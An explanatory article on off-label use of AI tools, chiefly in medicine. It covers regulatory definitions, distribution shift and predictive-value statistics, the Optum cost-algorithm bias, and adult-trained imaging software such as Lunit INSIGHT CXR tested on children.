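# Off-label use of AI systems: when tools are used beyond the purpose they were tested for

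## What counts as using an AI system off-label

Using an AI system off-label means using it outside the purpose its maker states. The term comes from medicine, where doctors have long prescribed approved drugs for patients or illnesses the label doesn't cover. A hospital uses AI off-label when it runs a program built for adults on a child, as does an employer that has a chatbot rank job applicants when the seller's terms forbid it. Off-label use is often lawful and sometimes works well, but usually nobody has tested the system for the new use, or not as carefully as for the original one.

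Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray program from the South Korean company Lunit, gives a plain case of off-label use. It scores a radiograph from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings and marks where on the image the suspected finding lies. Lunit trained it on 262,445 chest radiographs of adults and holds a European certificate for its use on people aged 14 and over. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran it on radiographs of 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a university hospital in Freiburg. One of them was a four-year-old with a malformation of the blood and lymph vessels in the chest wall. The program flagged the right area but wrongly labeled it as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air). A vessel malformation is not among the ten findings it can report. The program would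 presumably have mislabeled the same malformation in an adult the same way, but children have a different range of diseases, and a list of findings drawn up for adults fits that range less well.

The Freiburg team later ran the program on radiographs that the hospital had taken for ordinary reasons in 2021 and 2022, so no child's care depended on the result. Lunit gave technical support and is listed among the authors' affiliations, but it had no part in the study's design or analysis. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, separates off-label use from research, and the Freiburg run was strictly speaking research. It would have been off-label use if a doctor on the ward had used the same output to decide what to do for the child.

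Whether a use is off-label depends only on the product's intended purpose, which is the use for which the maker says it is meant, including who operates it, on whom and in what setting. Validation is a separate matter. It is testing that shows how well the product performs for a given purpose, on given people, in given conditions. The Freiburg researchers judged the program's overall performance on children clinically acceptable, but that did not bring children within the certificate. A fifteen-year-old is within it, although Lunit trained the software on adults. Off-label use is a reason to ask for evidence of how well the product performs, but that evidence may turn out to be favourable or unfavourable.

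### New people, new tasks, new settings

The four-year-old is an example of a new population. Age is the most common boundary in the medical literature, with good evidence behind it. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, and in 18 of them tools made for adults did worse on children. A population can also be new because its members have a milder or more advanced form of the disease than the people in the original tests.

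Using stroke software to diagnose patients instead of to prioritize scans is off-label because the task has changed, even if the patients, scanner and software are all the ones the maker had in mind. Several companies sell programs that scan brain images for a blocked large artery and move suspicious cases up the queue so that a specialist reads them sooner. This is triage, and the specialist still reads every scan, flagged or not. In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, wrote to health care providers because information from hospitals suggested that some of them might not know the programs' intended use. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) warns that the programs cannot rule out a blockage, and that relying on them for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. Some were not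 designed to examine every artery in the brain, so an unflagged scan may mean only that the blockage is in a vessel the program doesn't check.

A new setting is harder to notice, because the patient and the question can stay the same. Suppose a small hospital installs the same stroke software but has nobody on duty at night to read the scans it doesn't flag. The maker designed the software on the assumption that someone would read them. Without that reader, an unflagged scan becomes in effect a negative diagnosis, so the change of setting also changes the task. In practice, departures from the tested use overlap in this way. The technical setting counts too. *Off-label use of a medical device*, guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), lists among its off-label problems a laboratory test run with the wrong software, which led to incorrect results or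 delayed treatment.

### Contraindicated use, misuse, abuse and plain failure

Contraindicated use is use against a warning. In *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025) distinguish off-label prescriptions, which lack evidence of benefit, from contraindicated ones, which have evidence of risk. A prescription can be either, both or neither. In their sample of 1.6 million US outpatient prescriptions, 56% of those written for a labelled condition were contraindicated because the patient had another illness that made the drug risky, compared with 49% of off-label prescriptions.

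The same distinction applies to devices. The law-journal note *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) discusses *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a case about the da Vinci surgical robot. The FDA had approved the robot for keyhole surgery, but the manual warned against using it to remove the prostate of an obese patient. A surgeon did so anyway, and serious complications followed. The note classes this as off-label use, while describing the procedure itself as approved. "Contraindicated" seems the better word, since the maker had identified the danger and warned against it. The distinction is easy to miss with AI tools, because an age limit in a manual may mean either that the maker tested younger patients and got bad results or that it never tested them. A doctor ought to treat those two situations differently.

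Reasonably foreseeable misuse is off-label use that a maker could have expected from ordinary human behaviour. It requires neither a bad motive nor a bad outcome, although the word "misuse" suggests blame. For example, a tired doctor may take the absence of a stroke alert as reassurance, and since the FDA's letter no maker of such software could call this surprising. But *Data generated from 'Off-Label' Use of a device* (2022), a position paper from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies (the organisations that certify medical devices for the EU market), acknowledges that manufacturers often find future misuse difficult to predict.

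Deliberate abuse differs from off-label use in the user's aim. A doctor who runs a tool meant for adults on a child is trying to help, unlike someone who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner. Abuse can also be foreseeable, so the categories overlap somewhat, but they need different remedies because a clearer manual may correct a well-meaning user but won't stop a fraudster. European medicines law already separates them. Rusz, Ősz and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Label Medication*, describe a 2010 directive on the monitoring of side effects that lists use outside the authorised terms, medication error and misuse, and drug abuse as separate sources of harm.

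A tool can also fail when everyone follows the instructions. The FDA acknowledged in its stroke letter that performance in clinical practice may not match the data collected before a product went on sale. If the software misses a blockage in a patient it was intended for, in an artery it was designed to examine, with a specialist reading the scan as planned, the failure is on-label. It calls for a better product or better testing, because enforcing the intended use would not have prevented it.

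### How regulators word it

Off-label use has no single definition. The MHRA defines it as any use other than the one described in the manufacturer's instructions, and says that such use is at the user's own risk unless the manufacturer has approved it. This definition is very broad, and the agency's examples include using an insulin needle twice and altering a wheelchair to fit a docking system in a car. The agency says that anyone who has no alternative to off-label use should assess the risk in writing, tell the patient and record the fact.

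Team-NB noticed that the EU's Medical Device Regulation mentions "off-label use" and "misuse" without defining either, so it collected definitions from several organisations, including the MHRA. It defines off-label use as use outside the approved instructions, including the approved indications (the conditions a device is meant to diagnose or treat). Its first example is use outside a specified population, "such as paediatrics". Team-NB also distinguishes systematic off-label use, which is repeated or continuous, from the isolated case in which a doctor with no approved option uses a device off-label for one patient. The MHRA does not make this distinction. Manufacturers have to look for systematic off-label use, partly because it may indicate an unmet medical need.

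The EU's AI Act, which applies well beyond medicine, does not define "off-label". In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, point 12 defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements show what that use is. Point 13 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is out of line with the intended purpose and may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left both points unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

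If a doctor had relied on the program for the four-year-old, that use would have been outside the intended purpose under all three approaches, assuming the instructions match the certificate. The approaches can give different results when a sales brochure describes more uses than the manual allows. For example, a manual might limit a tool to adults while the brochure shows it at work in a children's ward. Under the MHRA's wording, using the tool on a child is still off-label. Under the AI Act, the brochure is evidence of the intended purpose, so the maker would struggle to argue that the same use falls outside it. US law leans toward the AI Act's approach. According to the 2024 law-journal note, the FDA may consult press releases, training documents and even consumers' actual habits when it determines what a device is for. Article 3 of the AI Act also has no term for a use that is outside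 the intended purpose and that nobody could have foreseen. "Off-label use" covers that case, which is one reason to keep the older term.

### Where the term comes from

The "label" in "off-label" is the official text that accompanies a drug, listing the conditions it treats, the doses and the warnings. In the United States, the FDA approves that text along with the drug. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains that the agency has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, so a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for something the agency has never reviewed. The US Supreme Court has called off-label prescribing an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's mission, in a passage quoted in *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*. Rusz and colleagues report that European pharmaceutical law neither forbids nor authorises the practice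 and leaves the responsibility with the prescriber.

Makers have much less freedom than doctors. In 1950, according to the law firm Mintz (2017), a US appeals court held that a company had misbranded its product by advertising it in newspapers for arthritis and rheumatism, which its label did not mention. In 1972 the FDA proposed a rule on off-label prescribing, and in 1981 another appeals court cited that proposal as the basis of the agency's advice to a doctor. The same division applies to devices. A doctor may use an approved device for another purpose when treating patients, as long as nobody alters it, but the FDA treats a company's promotion of that purpose as evidence of misbranding. FDA guidance does let companies give hospitals and insurers some truthful information that goes beyond the approved indication.

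*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) examined how often doctors prescribe drugs off-label and on what evidence. Radley and colleagues took 160 commonly prescribed drugs, matched each recorded use in 2001 to a diagnosis, and graded the scientific support for the off-label uses. Off-label uses made up 21% of the total, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Blankart and Lichtenberg's newer estimate, for 2016 to 2021, is 25%, or 44% if one considers only the condition tied to the particular prescription and ignores the patient's other illnesses. They did not grade the evidence behind each use, so the older survey is still more useful on that point.

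An off-label treatment with weak evidence behind it may later turn out to work or to do harm. Doctors gave tocilizumab, a drug for chronic inflammatory diseases, to patients with the rare Castleman's disease, and the results were good enough that Japan approved it for that condition. The FDA had approved hormone replacement therapy for symptoms of menopause, and doctors began prescribing it to prevent heart disease because observational studies looked promising. A randomised trial then showed that it increased both heart disease and breast cancer (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025, *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*).

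### How far the comparison with drugs carries over

Drugs and AI systems go untested for some uses for similar economic reasons. Kadiyala and colleagues studied trazodone, an antidepressant that Americans mostly take for insomnia, and found that spending on this off-label use reached nearly $195 million in 2019. A randomised trial for drug approval typically costs about $19 million, but no manufacturer had much reason to pay for one, since the drug was already selling and the result might have been unwelcome. Agarwal and colleagues similarly attribute the shortage of X-ray software for children to a smaller market, images that are harder to obtain and the small number of specialists available to annotate them. In both fields, the people left out of testing often have no approved alternative, which is why doctors use off-label products for them.

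Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Unlike a tablet, software can change after a hospital has bought it, and US law lets a device maker submit a plan of future changes with its application. The version in use may therefore differ from the one researchers validated (the Freiburg team tested version 3.1.4.4), and a use that was outside the intended purpose last year may be inside it now. Makers can also withdraw or restrict a product in a way no drug company can. Under the AI Act, a "recall" includes disabling the use of a system.

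Software can also record how people use it. Team-NB's paper treats some off-label use as inevitable because the manufacturer does not directly supervise each device, and it describes manufacturers learning of such use by searching the medical literature. That reasoning fits a catheter better than it fits software. A medical image file normally includes the patient's age or date of birth, so a program receiving it could count its patients under 14, if the hospital and privacy law allowed it. France has done something similar by hand for medicines. Its regulator could issue a temporary recommendation for a particular off-label use, and doctors then followed a protocol that produced data on how patients fared.

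Software can also be used off-label without anyone deciding to do so, whereas off-label prescribing is deliberate "almost without exception", according to Rusz and colleagues. If a hospital's network sends every chest film to the X-ray program, the children's films go too, and in Team-NB's terms the off-label use is systematic from the first day.

Off-label use of AI differs from off-label prescribing most in who the user is. Drug law tolerates off-label prescribing because a trained professional chooses the drug, knows the alternatives and is accountable for the choice. According to the 2024 law-journal note, even doctors may lack the expertise to judge an AI device outside its tested use, and a person asking a chatbot about a lump has no professional intermediary. The AI Act places duties on deployers, meaning the organisations and professionals that put a system to use, and exempts individuals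 acting in a purely personal capacity. However, software output is usually information that someone can disregard, whereas a patient cannot reject a drug already in the bloodstream. A radiologist who looked at the four-year-old's film, for example, could have rejected the word "effusion".

### Why general-purpose models fit the term badly

For a program like Lunit's, the maker's stated purpose, the uses somebody has tested and the software's abilities largely match. It does one job on one kind of image, and both the certificate and the tests concern that job. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single purpose against which to measure its performance. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, but it defines a general-purpose model by its ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

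CEE Legal Matters, a publication for lawyers, offers a hypothetical in which Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. This use is off-label according to the maker's policy, and it may shift legal duties onto the employer. It is still within the assistant's ordinary capabilities, since a model that can summarise a document can summarise a CV. The ban doesn't indicate whether anyone has tested the assistant for fairness or accuracy in hiring. A company may forbid a use because tests went badly, because it ran none, or because its lawyers disliked the risk. Authorised uses may also be untested. A maker that invites people to use a model for "everyday questions" has authorised thousands of uses, most of which nobody has tested individually.

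"Off-label" could mean any use that nobody has validated, but that would cover nearly everything people do with a chatbot, so the term would no longer distinguish one use from another. It could instead mean use outside the purposes the maker states. Very little would then count as off-label, and the maker could change what counts by editing a web page. A third possibility comes from pharmacy, which distinguishes an approved drug in an unapproved use from an unlicensed drug, which no authority has approved for sale in the country. When someone asks for a diagnosis from a chatbot that no regulator has reviewed as a medical device, the chatbot seems more like the unlicensed drug, because it never had a medical label to depart from.

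The second meaning is more usable, provided that one also asks each time whether the use was tested. Oddly, it means that a person who shows a chatbot a photograph of a rash may be on-label one month and off-label the next because the company has reworded its terms, even though the evidence on how well the model recognises rashes has not changed.

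## Why test results may not carry over to a new use

A tool that did well in testing can do badly in a new use even if nothing was wrong with the software or the test, because most accuracy figures depend partly on who was tested. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, illustrates what the usual figures mean. Surgeons can use it to choose between a more extensive and a more conservative operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) analyse its results for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They count an estimate of 10% or more as high risk. This cut-off is the operating threshold, the score at or above which a tool reports a finding.

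Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A woman with a worrying result will care most about the PPV, because nobody yet knows whether her tumour is malignant.

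The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the tool gives a random woman with a malignant tumour a higher score than a random woman with a benign one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1; ADNEX got 0.91. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when the scores are far from the actual risks. Dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold. ADNEX did less well on calibration, which is the match between estimated and actual risk. There were 23% more malignant tumours than its estimates implied.

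Distribution shift is a difference between the data a tool was built and tested on and the data it is used on. Researchers write x for the input, such as an X-ray, and y for the correct answer the tool is meant to predict, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. P(x) describes how common each kind of input is, P(y) how common the condition is, and P(y|x) how likely the condition is given a particular input. *SHIFT15M* (2021), a paper introducing a fashion dataset, uses these terms to define three kinds of shift, and the definitions also apply to medicine. Below, P₁ stands for the original testing and P₂ for the new use.

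### Different inputs

In covariate shift the inputs change but their meaning doesn't:

P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x), while P₁(y|x) = P₂(y|x)

A perfect tool would still give each patient the right risk. Real tools are reliable mainly for the kinds of input they had plenty of in training, and some rely on features that have little to do with the disease. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a program trained on 17,587 radiographs to detect hip fractures. Its AUC was 0.78 on test images from the same source. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request, among other things, it dropped to 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. Much of the program's apparent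 skill had come from traces of who the patient was and how the hospital had handled the scan. A clinic with a single scanner would lose some of those clues. (Strictly speaking, P(y|x) changes in that case too, because the scanner model no longer goes with the same risk. Real moves seldom change only one term.)

A tool's AUC can fall even when the tool hasn't got worse, because patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. For 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC was 0.76 in the data that developers had used and 0.64 in new data from clinical trials. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the trial participants being more alike. More careful measurement can also worsen a model's performance if the developers built it on rougher data.

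Some software can detect unfamiliar inputs, but an input that looks familiar can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the condition has become rarer or the input now means something else.

### A rarer or commoner condition

In prior probability shift, the condition becomes rarer or commoner, but people who have it look the same to the tool as before, and so do people who don't:

P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y), while P₁(x|y) = P₂(x|y)

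Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, because each describes only one of the two groups. PPV mixes the groups, so it changes. Call the prevalence p, meaning the share of people who have the condition. People who have it and get flagged make up sensitivity × p of everyone tested. People who don't have it and get flagged anyway make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

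PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people at a hospital where 20% have the condition. It flags 180 of the 200 who have it and 80 of the 800 who don't, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 180/260, or 69%. If the same tool is used on 1,000 people at a general practice where 2% have the condition, it flags 18 of the 20 who have it and 98 of the 980 who don't, and the PPV falls to 18/116, or about 16%. Most flags are now false alarms, although the software hasn't changed. An unflagged result is more reassuring than at the hospital, because the tool misses 2 people per 1,000 tested instead of 20.

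Prevalence often differs even between hospitals that see the same kind of patient. In one study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres, 26% of patients at the oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the others.

If only P(y) has changed, the remedy is simple and doesn't require retraining the tool. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct a tool's probabilities with Bayes' theorem. The correction in effect multiplies the odds of disease by the ratio of the new background odds to the old. For a flagged patient in the example, this lowers the probability of disease from 69% to 16%.

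Usually, though, more than P(y) changes, because people who go to a specialist hospital tend to be sicker than people with the same condition elsewhere. Doctors call the resulting change in a test's accuracy the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of his patients with cold-like symptoms have. One report compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. A second report, from the general population, gives 72% and 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. Both calculations use a prevalence of 10%, so the doctor could not have discovered the problem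 from the PPV formula alone.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes". A review of 23 meta-analyses, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found a statistically significant link between these measures and prevalence in about one in three. The advice seems reasonable for a small change in the patient population but risky for a move from a specialist clinic to general practice.

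### The same input with a new meaning

In concept shift the relation between input and condition changes:

P₁(y|x) ≠ P₂(y|x), even if P₁(x) = P₂(x)

A change in prevalence also alters P(y|x), but by a calculable amount. Concept shift changes P(y|x) in an unknown way, so it is much harder to correct. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy haze on a chest X-ray that a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

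EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk in a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, according to the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average estimate was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average estimate had risen to 7.6%. The estimates rose because patients were older on average, while better surgery and anaesthesia probably improved survival for patients with the same risk factors. The AUC showed no steady decline over the decade, so someone who checked only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

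The same kind of change can go unnoticed when data come from a form. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, so a "no" on the form meant different things in different clinics.

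### Cost as a stand-in for need

A tool can also accurately predict something other than what the user needs to know. The best-known case is a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing help and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool predicted each patient's medical costs from insurance claims, excluding race, but the hospital treated the score as a measure of health need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

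The tool predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

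They also trained new models that differed only in the outcome each predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which would matter to an insurer planning its budget but much less to a nurse looking for the sickest people.

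The hospital used the tool for its stated purpose, finding people with complex health needs, which is not off-label use in the strict sense. But the quantity the tool predicted didn't match that purpose, so checking the label would not have helped.

The algorithm's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as white patients by 84%. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reported that Optum publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use other data to select patients. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce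 evidence against the study.

The study's description of one product is now out of date, but the practice has continued. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that developers should not be able to sell a cost predictor as a measure of "health needs". The same year, a federal rule prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", with compliance due by May 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* called the government's enforcement plans unclear. A court has since struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but the US Department of Health and Human Services said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

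### A different reader

Some accuracy figures describe the software alone, and others describe the software used with a trained reader. Suppose a specialist reviews the 116 people flagged at the general practice and correctly dismisses 80 of the 98 false alarms while keeping all 18 true ones. Half of the remaining 36 people have the condition. If a less experienced doctor acts on every flag, the share with the condition stays at 16%.

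The evidence on how well users correct a tool is mostly indirect. In the cost study, doctors had a say in who joined the programme and could have favoured sicker patients. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%, so the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge how well a tool's scores match the risks of a whole population. This may partly explain why the doctors corrected so little.

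Users sometimes also supply the input. The Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, depends partly on whether the doctor thinks another diagnosis is less likely. Studies have found that doctors agree only moderately on this judgment, so two doctors may give the same patient different scores.

### Evidence that could justify a new use

A hospital can start with local validation, which means running the tool on its own patients without using the output in their care, then comparing the output with what turns out to be true. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) recommend this before any new site adopts a model, and cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases with the less common outcome. At 2% prevalence, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients, which could take a small hospital years to collect.

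A local validation detects changes in inputs, prevalence and meaning together, without anyone having to work out which occurred. It won't detect a wrong target unless the hospital compares the scores with the outcome it cares about. The care-management tool, for example, would have passed a local test that compared its scores with costs. The result also applies only to one place and period, and using the tool can make that result out of date. If doctors successfully treat the patients it flags, fewer of them fall ill, and the tool's predictions start to look too high.

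If the tool ranks local patients well but flags too many or too few, the hospital can reset the threshold, as researchers have had to do when running adult software on children. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about which errors are worse. A 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold between 5% and 40%. Compared with giving all 894 women the extensive operation, using ADNEX at 10% would spare 296 women with benign tumours but miss 20 malignant ones. If each miss counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the spared operations. The net gain is equivalent to 116 spared operations, which is fairly modest for a model with an AUC of 0.91.

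Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it doesn't improve how well the tool ranks people by risk. To restore a PPV of 69% at 2% prevalence while still catching 90% of sick people, the example tool would need a specificity of about 99.2%. Raising the threshold could achieve that specificity only by missing more sick people. Recalibration, which adjusts the risk estimates themselves, has a similar limit. The developers of SCORE2, a European heart-risk model, calibrated it separately for four regions, yet *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites Dutch analyses in which it performed worse for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin.

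Neither step shows whether patients end up better off. That requires a study of outcomes, ideally a trial that randomly assigns patients or clinics to the tool. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to such a trial. It studied 9,266 high-risk adults on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of needing emergency or hospital care, while another switched to ranking them by how much care management was likely to reduce that risk. Relative to the first group, the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months (a member-month is one person enrolled for one month). This suggests that even an accurate measure of risk may be the wrong basis for choosing patients when a programme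 has limited places. But managers decided which clinics switched, so the assignment was not random, and several authors list an affiliation with Waymark, the company that ran the programme.

A randomised trial would deal with the first of those weaknesses, but its result might still not hold elsewhere. Sheth and colleagues note that trials of care management found large reductions in hospital use in suburban California, rural Tennessee and Philadelphia, while a well-known trial of the Camden Coalition's programme found none.

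## Tools tested on adults and used on children, and other untested groups

Most of the measured cases of a tool being used on a new population involve children. Researchers typically take software built for adults, run it on stored scans of children and compare the output with a specialist's reading. Laborie and colleagues looked for such tests published between 2014 and June 2025 that included results for the software used exactly as doctors would use it on adults. They found 20 among 5,642 abstracts, covering X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone-density scans. Half of the 20 tested commercial products. By the reviewers' count, the software did worse on children in all but two.

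### Where adult tools lost accuracy

Performance dropped most in finding lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that can be a sign of cancer. Published sensitivities for adults range from 68% to 100%. In 30 patients aged 12 to 18, a Siemens program found 39% of the nodules on images 1 mm thick and 26% on images 3 mm thick. Excluding nodules smaller than the software was specified to detect raised those figures to 68% and 49%. Even the program's best result only matched the bottom of the adult range, although these patients were teenagers, whose chests are much more like adults' than toddlers' are.

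Another test, on 59 patients aged 4 to 17, compared two nodule finders. The older type, which uses image features chosen by engineers, fell from 83.9% sensitivity in adults to 68.4% in children. The deep-learning type, which learns its own features from examples, fell from 95.5% to 53.1%. A hospital that chose between them on the adult results would have picked the less sensitive one for children. The children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm across and the adults' 11.0 mm, and the researchers attributed the difference in performance to size. The tools might therefore do just as badly on adults with unusually small nodules.

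A tool can also remain as sensitive in a new group of patients but give more false alarms. A program that judges whether thyroid nodules are malignant caught 87% of the cancers in adults and 87.5% in patients aged 21 and under, but its specificity fell from 52% in adults to 36% in the younger group. Nearly two-thirds of the young patients with a harmless nodule would have got a worrying result.

The finding that software did worse on children in 18 of 20 studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the studies did not test the software on adults and took the adult score from another paper, which used different patients and scanners. The 18 include a program that outlines regions of the brain on MRI, even though it scored higher on children aged two to four than the adult scores the review quotes for comparison. Some of the studies also share patients, so the 20 studies cover only 16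 sets of images. Studies that tested the same program on both groups are more convincing. One such program, for pneumonia on chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.95 in adults and 0.82 in children. TotalSegmentator, which outlines organs on CT, scored 0.81 in adults and 0.73 in children on the Dice scale, where 0 means no overlap with an expert's outline and 1 means a perfect match. Its score for the adrenal glands was 40% to 49% lower in children.

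### Why the youngest children fare worst

Most of these results vary too much by age to treat children as a single group. A program that traces the edge of the lungs on an X-ray scored 0.95 on the Dice scale in adults, 0.94 at ages 11 to 17, 0.83 at ages 2 to 10 and 0.37 below the age of two. The drop is negligible for teenagers but makes the outline useless for babies. Laborie and colleagues found that performance was worse at younger ages in every type of task, and worst at age two and under.

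Anatomy explains much of the problem. A baby's lungs look triangular on an X-ray, the diaphragm sits higher and the heart takes up more of the chest. The thymus, a gland that shrinks as children grow up, casts a shadow that is rare in the adult images the software was built on. A healthy, growing child's vertebrae are often slightly wedge-shaped, which in an adult would suggest a fracture. SpineAnalyzer, a semi-automated program for finding such fractures, detects up to 94% of them in adults, according to published reports, but it detected only 18% in a group of 137 children.

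*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reports an experiment that helps to separate the effects of children's anatomy from those of poor image quality, another likely source of error because small children move during X-rays. The researchers trained models to recognise an enlarged heart on four different collections of adult X-rays, then tested them on healthy adults and children. False alarms had no consistent relation to age in adults, but in children under 11 they became steadily more common the younger the child (a correlation with age of −0.93), whichever collection the model was trained on. Matching the contrast of the children's images to that of the adults' did not reduce the false alarms.

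Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran Lunit's chest X-ray program, which the Freiburg team later tested, on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 and under in South Korea, when the product was intended for people aged 19 and over. One X-ray was of a three-month-old boy whose heart was half as wide as his chest. That is the upper limit of normal for an adult, but in a newborn anything below 60% is normal. The program gave him a score of 56 out of 100 for an enlarged heart, far above its threshold of 15. In a healthy four-month-old girl, it flagged the thymus as consolidation and a nodule, with a score of 88.

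Overall, the program classified 87.5% of the X-rays correctly. Only 347 of them showed anything wrong, so a program that called every child healthy would have been correct for 84.7%. Shin and colleagues then set aside enlarged hearts, for which children need a different standard, and examined the remaining errors. Children aged two or under made up a third of the sample but 81.5% of these errors. By those figures, the program was wrong about roughly one in four of the youngest children and about 3% of the rest. Without the youngest children and without enlarged hearts, accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the 97–99% that the maker reports for adults.

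These results probably overstate the program's accuracy somewhat. The radiologist who supplied the correct answers could see the program's output while deciding and then accepted or rejected it, which makes agreement more likely. But the difference between age groups is too large for this to explain.

### The Freiburg children and the choice of threshold

Agarwal and colleagues avoided this weakness in Freiburg. Their radiologist read the 958 X-rays in a separate session, using laboratory results, CT scans and medical histories where available, and two radiologists re-examined every case where that reading disagreed with the original hospital report. Two hundred of the children, aged 2 to 14, had at least one relevant finding. The program's AUC was 0.94, which is very good for a tool used outside its certification.

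Age mattered here too, but only for false alarms. At the maker's threshold of 15, the program caught 88.1% of the abnormal X-rays at ages two to six and 86.2% at ages 7 to 14. It correctly identified 74% of the normal X-rays in the younger group and 90.3% in the older one. The researchers again suspect the thymus, along with blood vessels that stand out more in small children lying on their backs.

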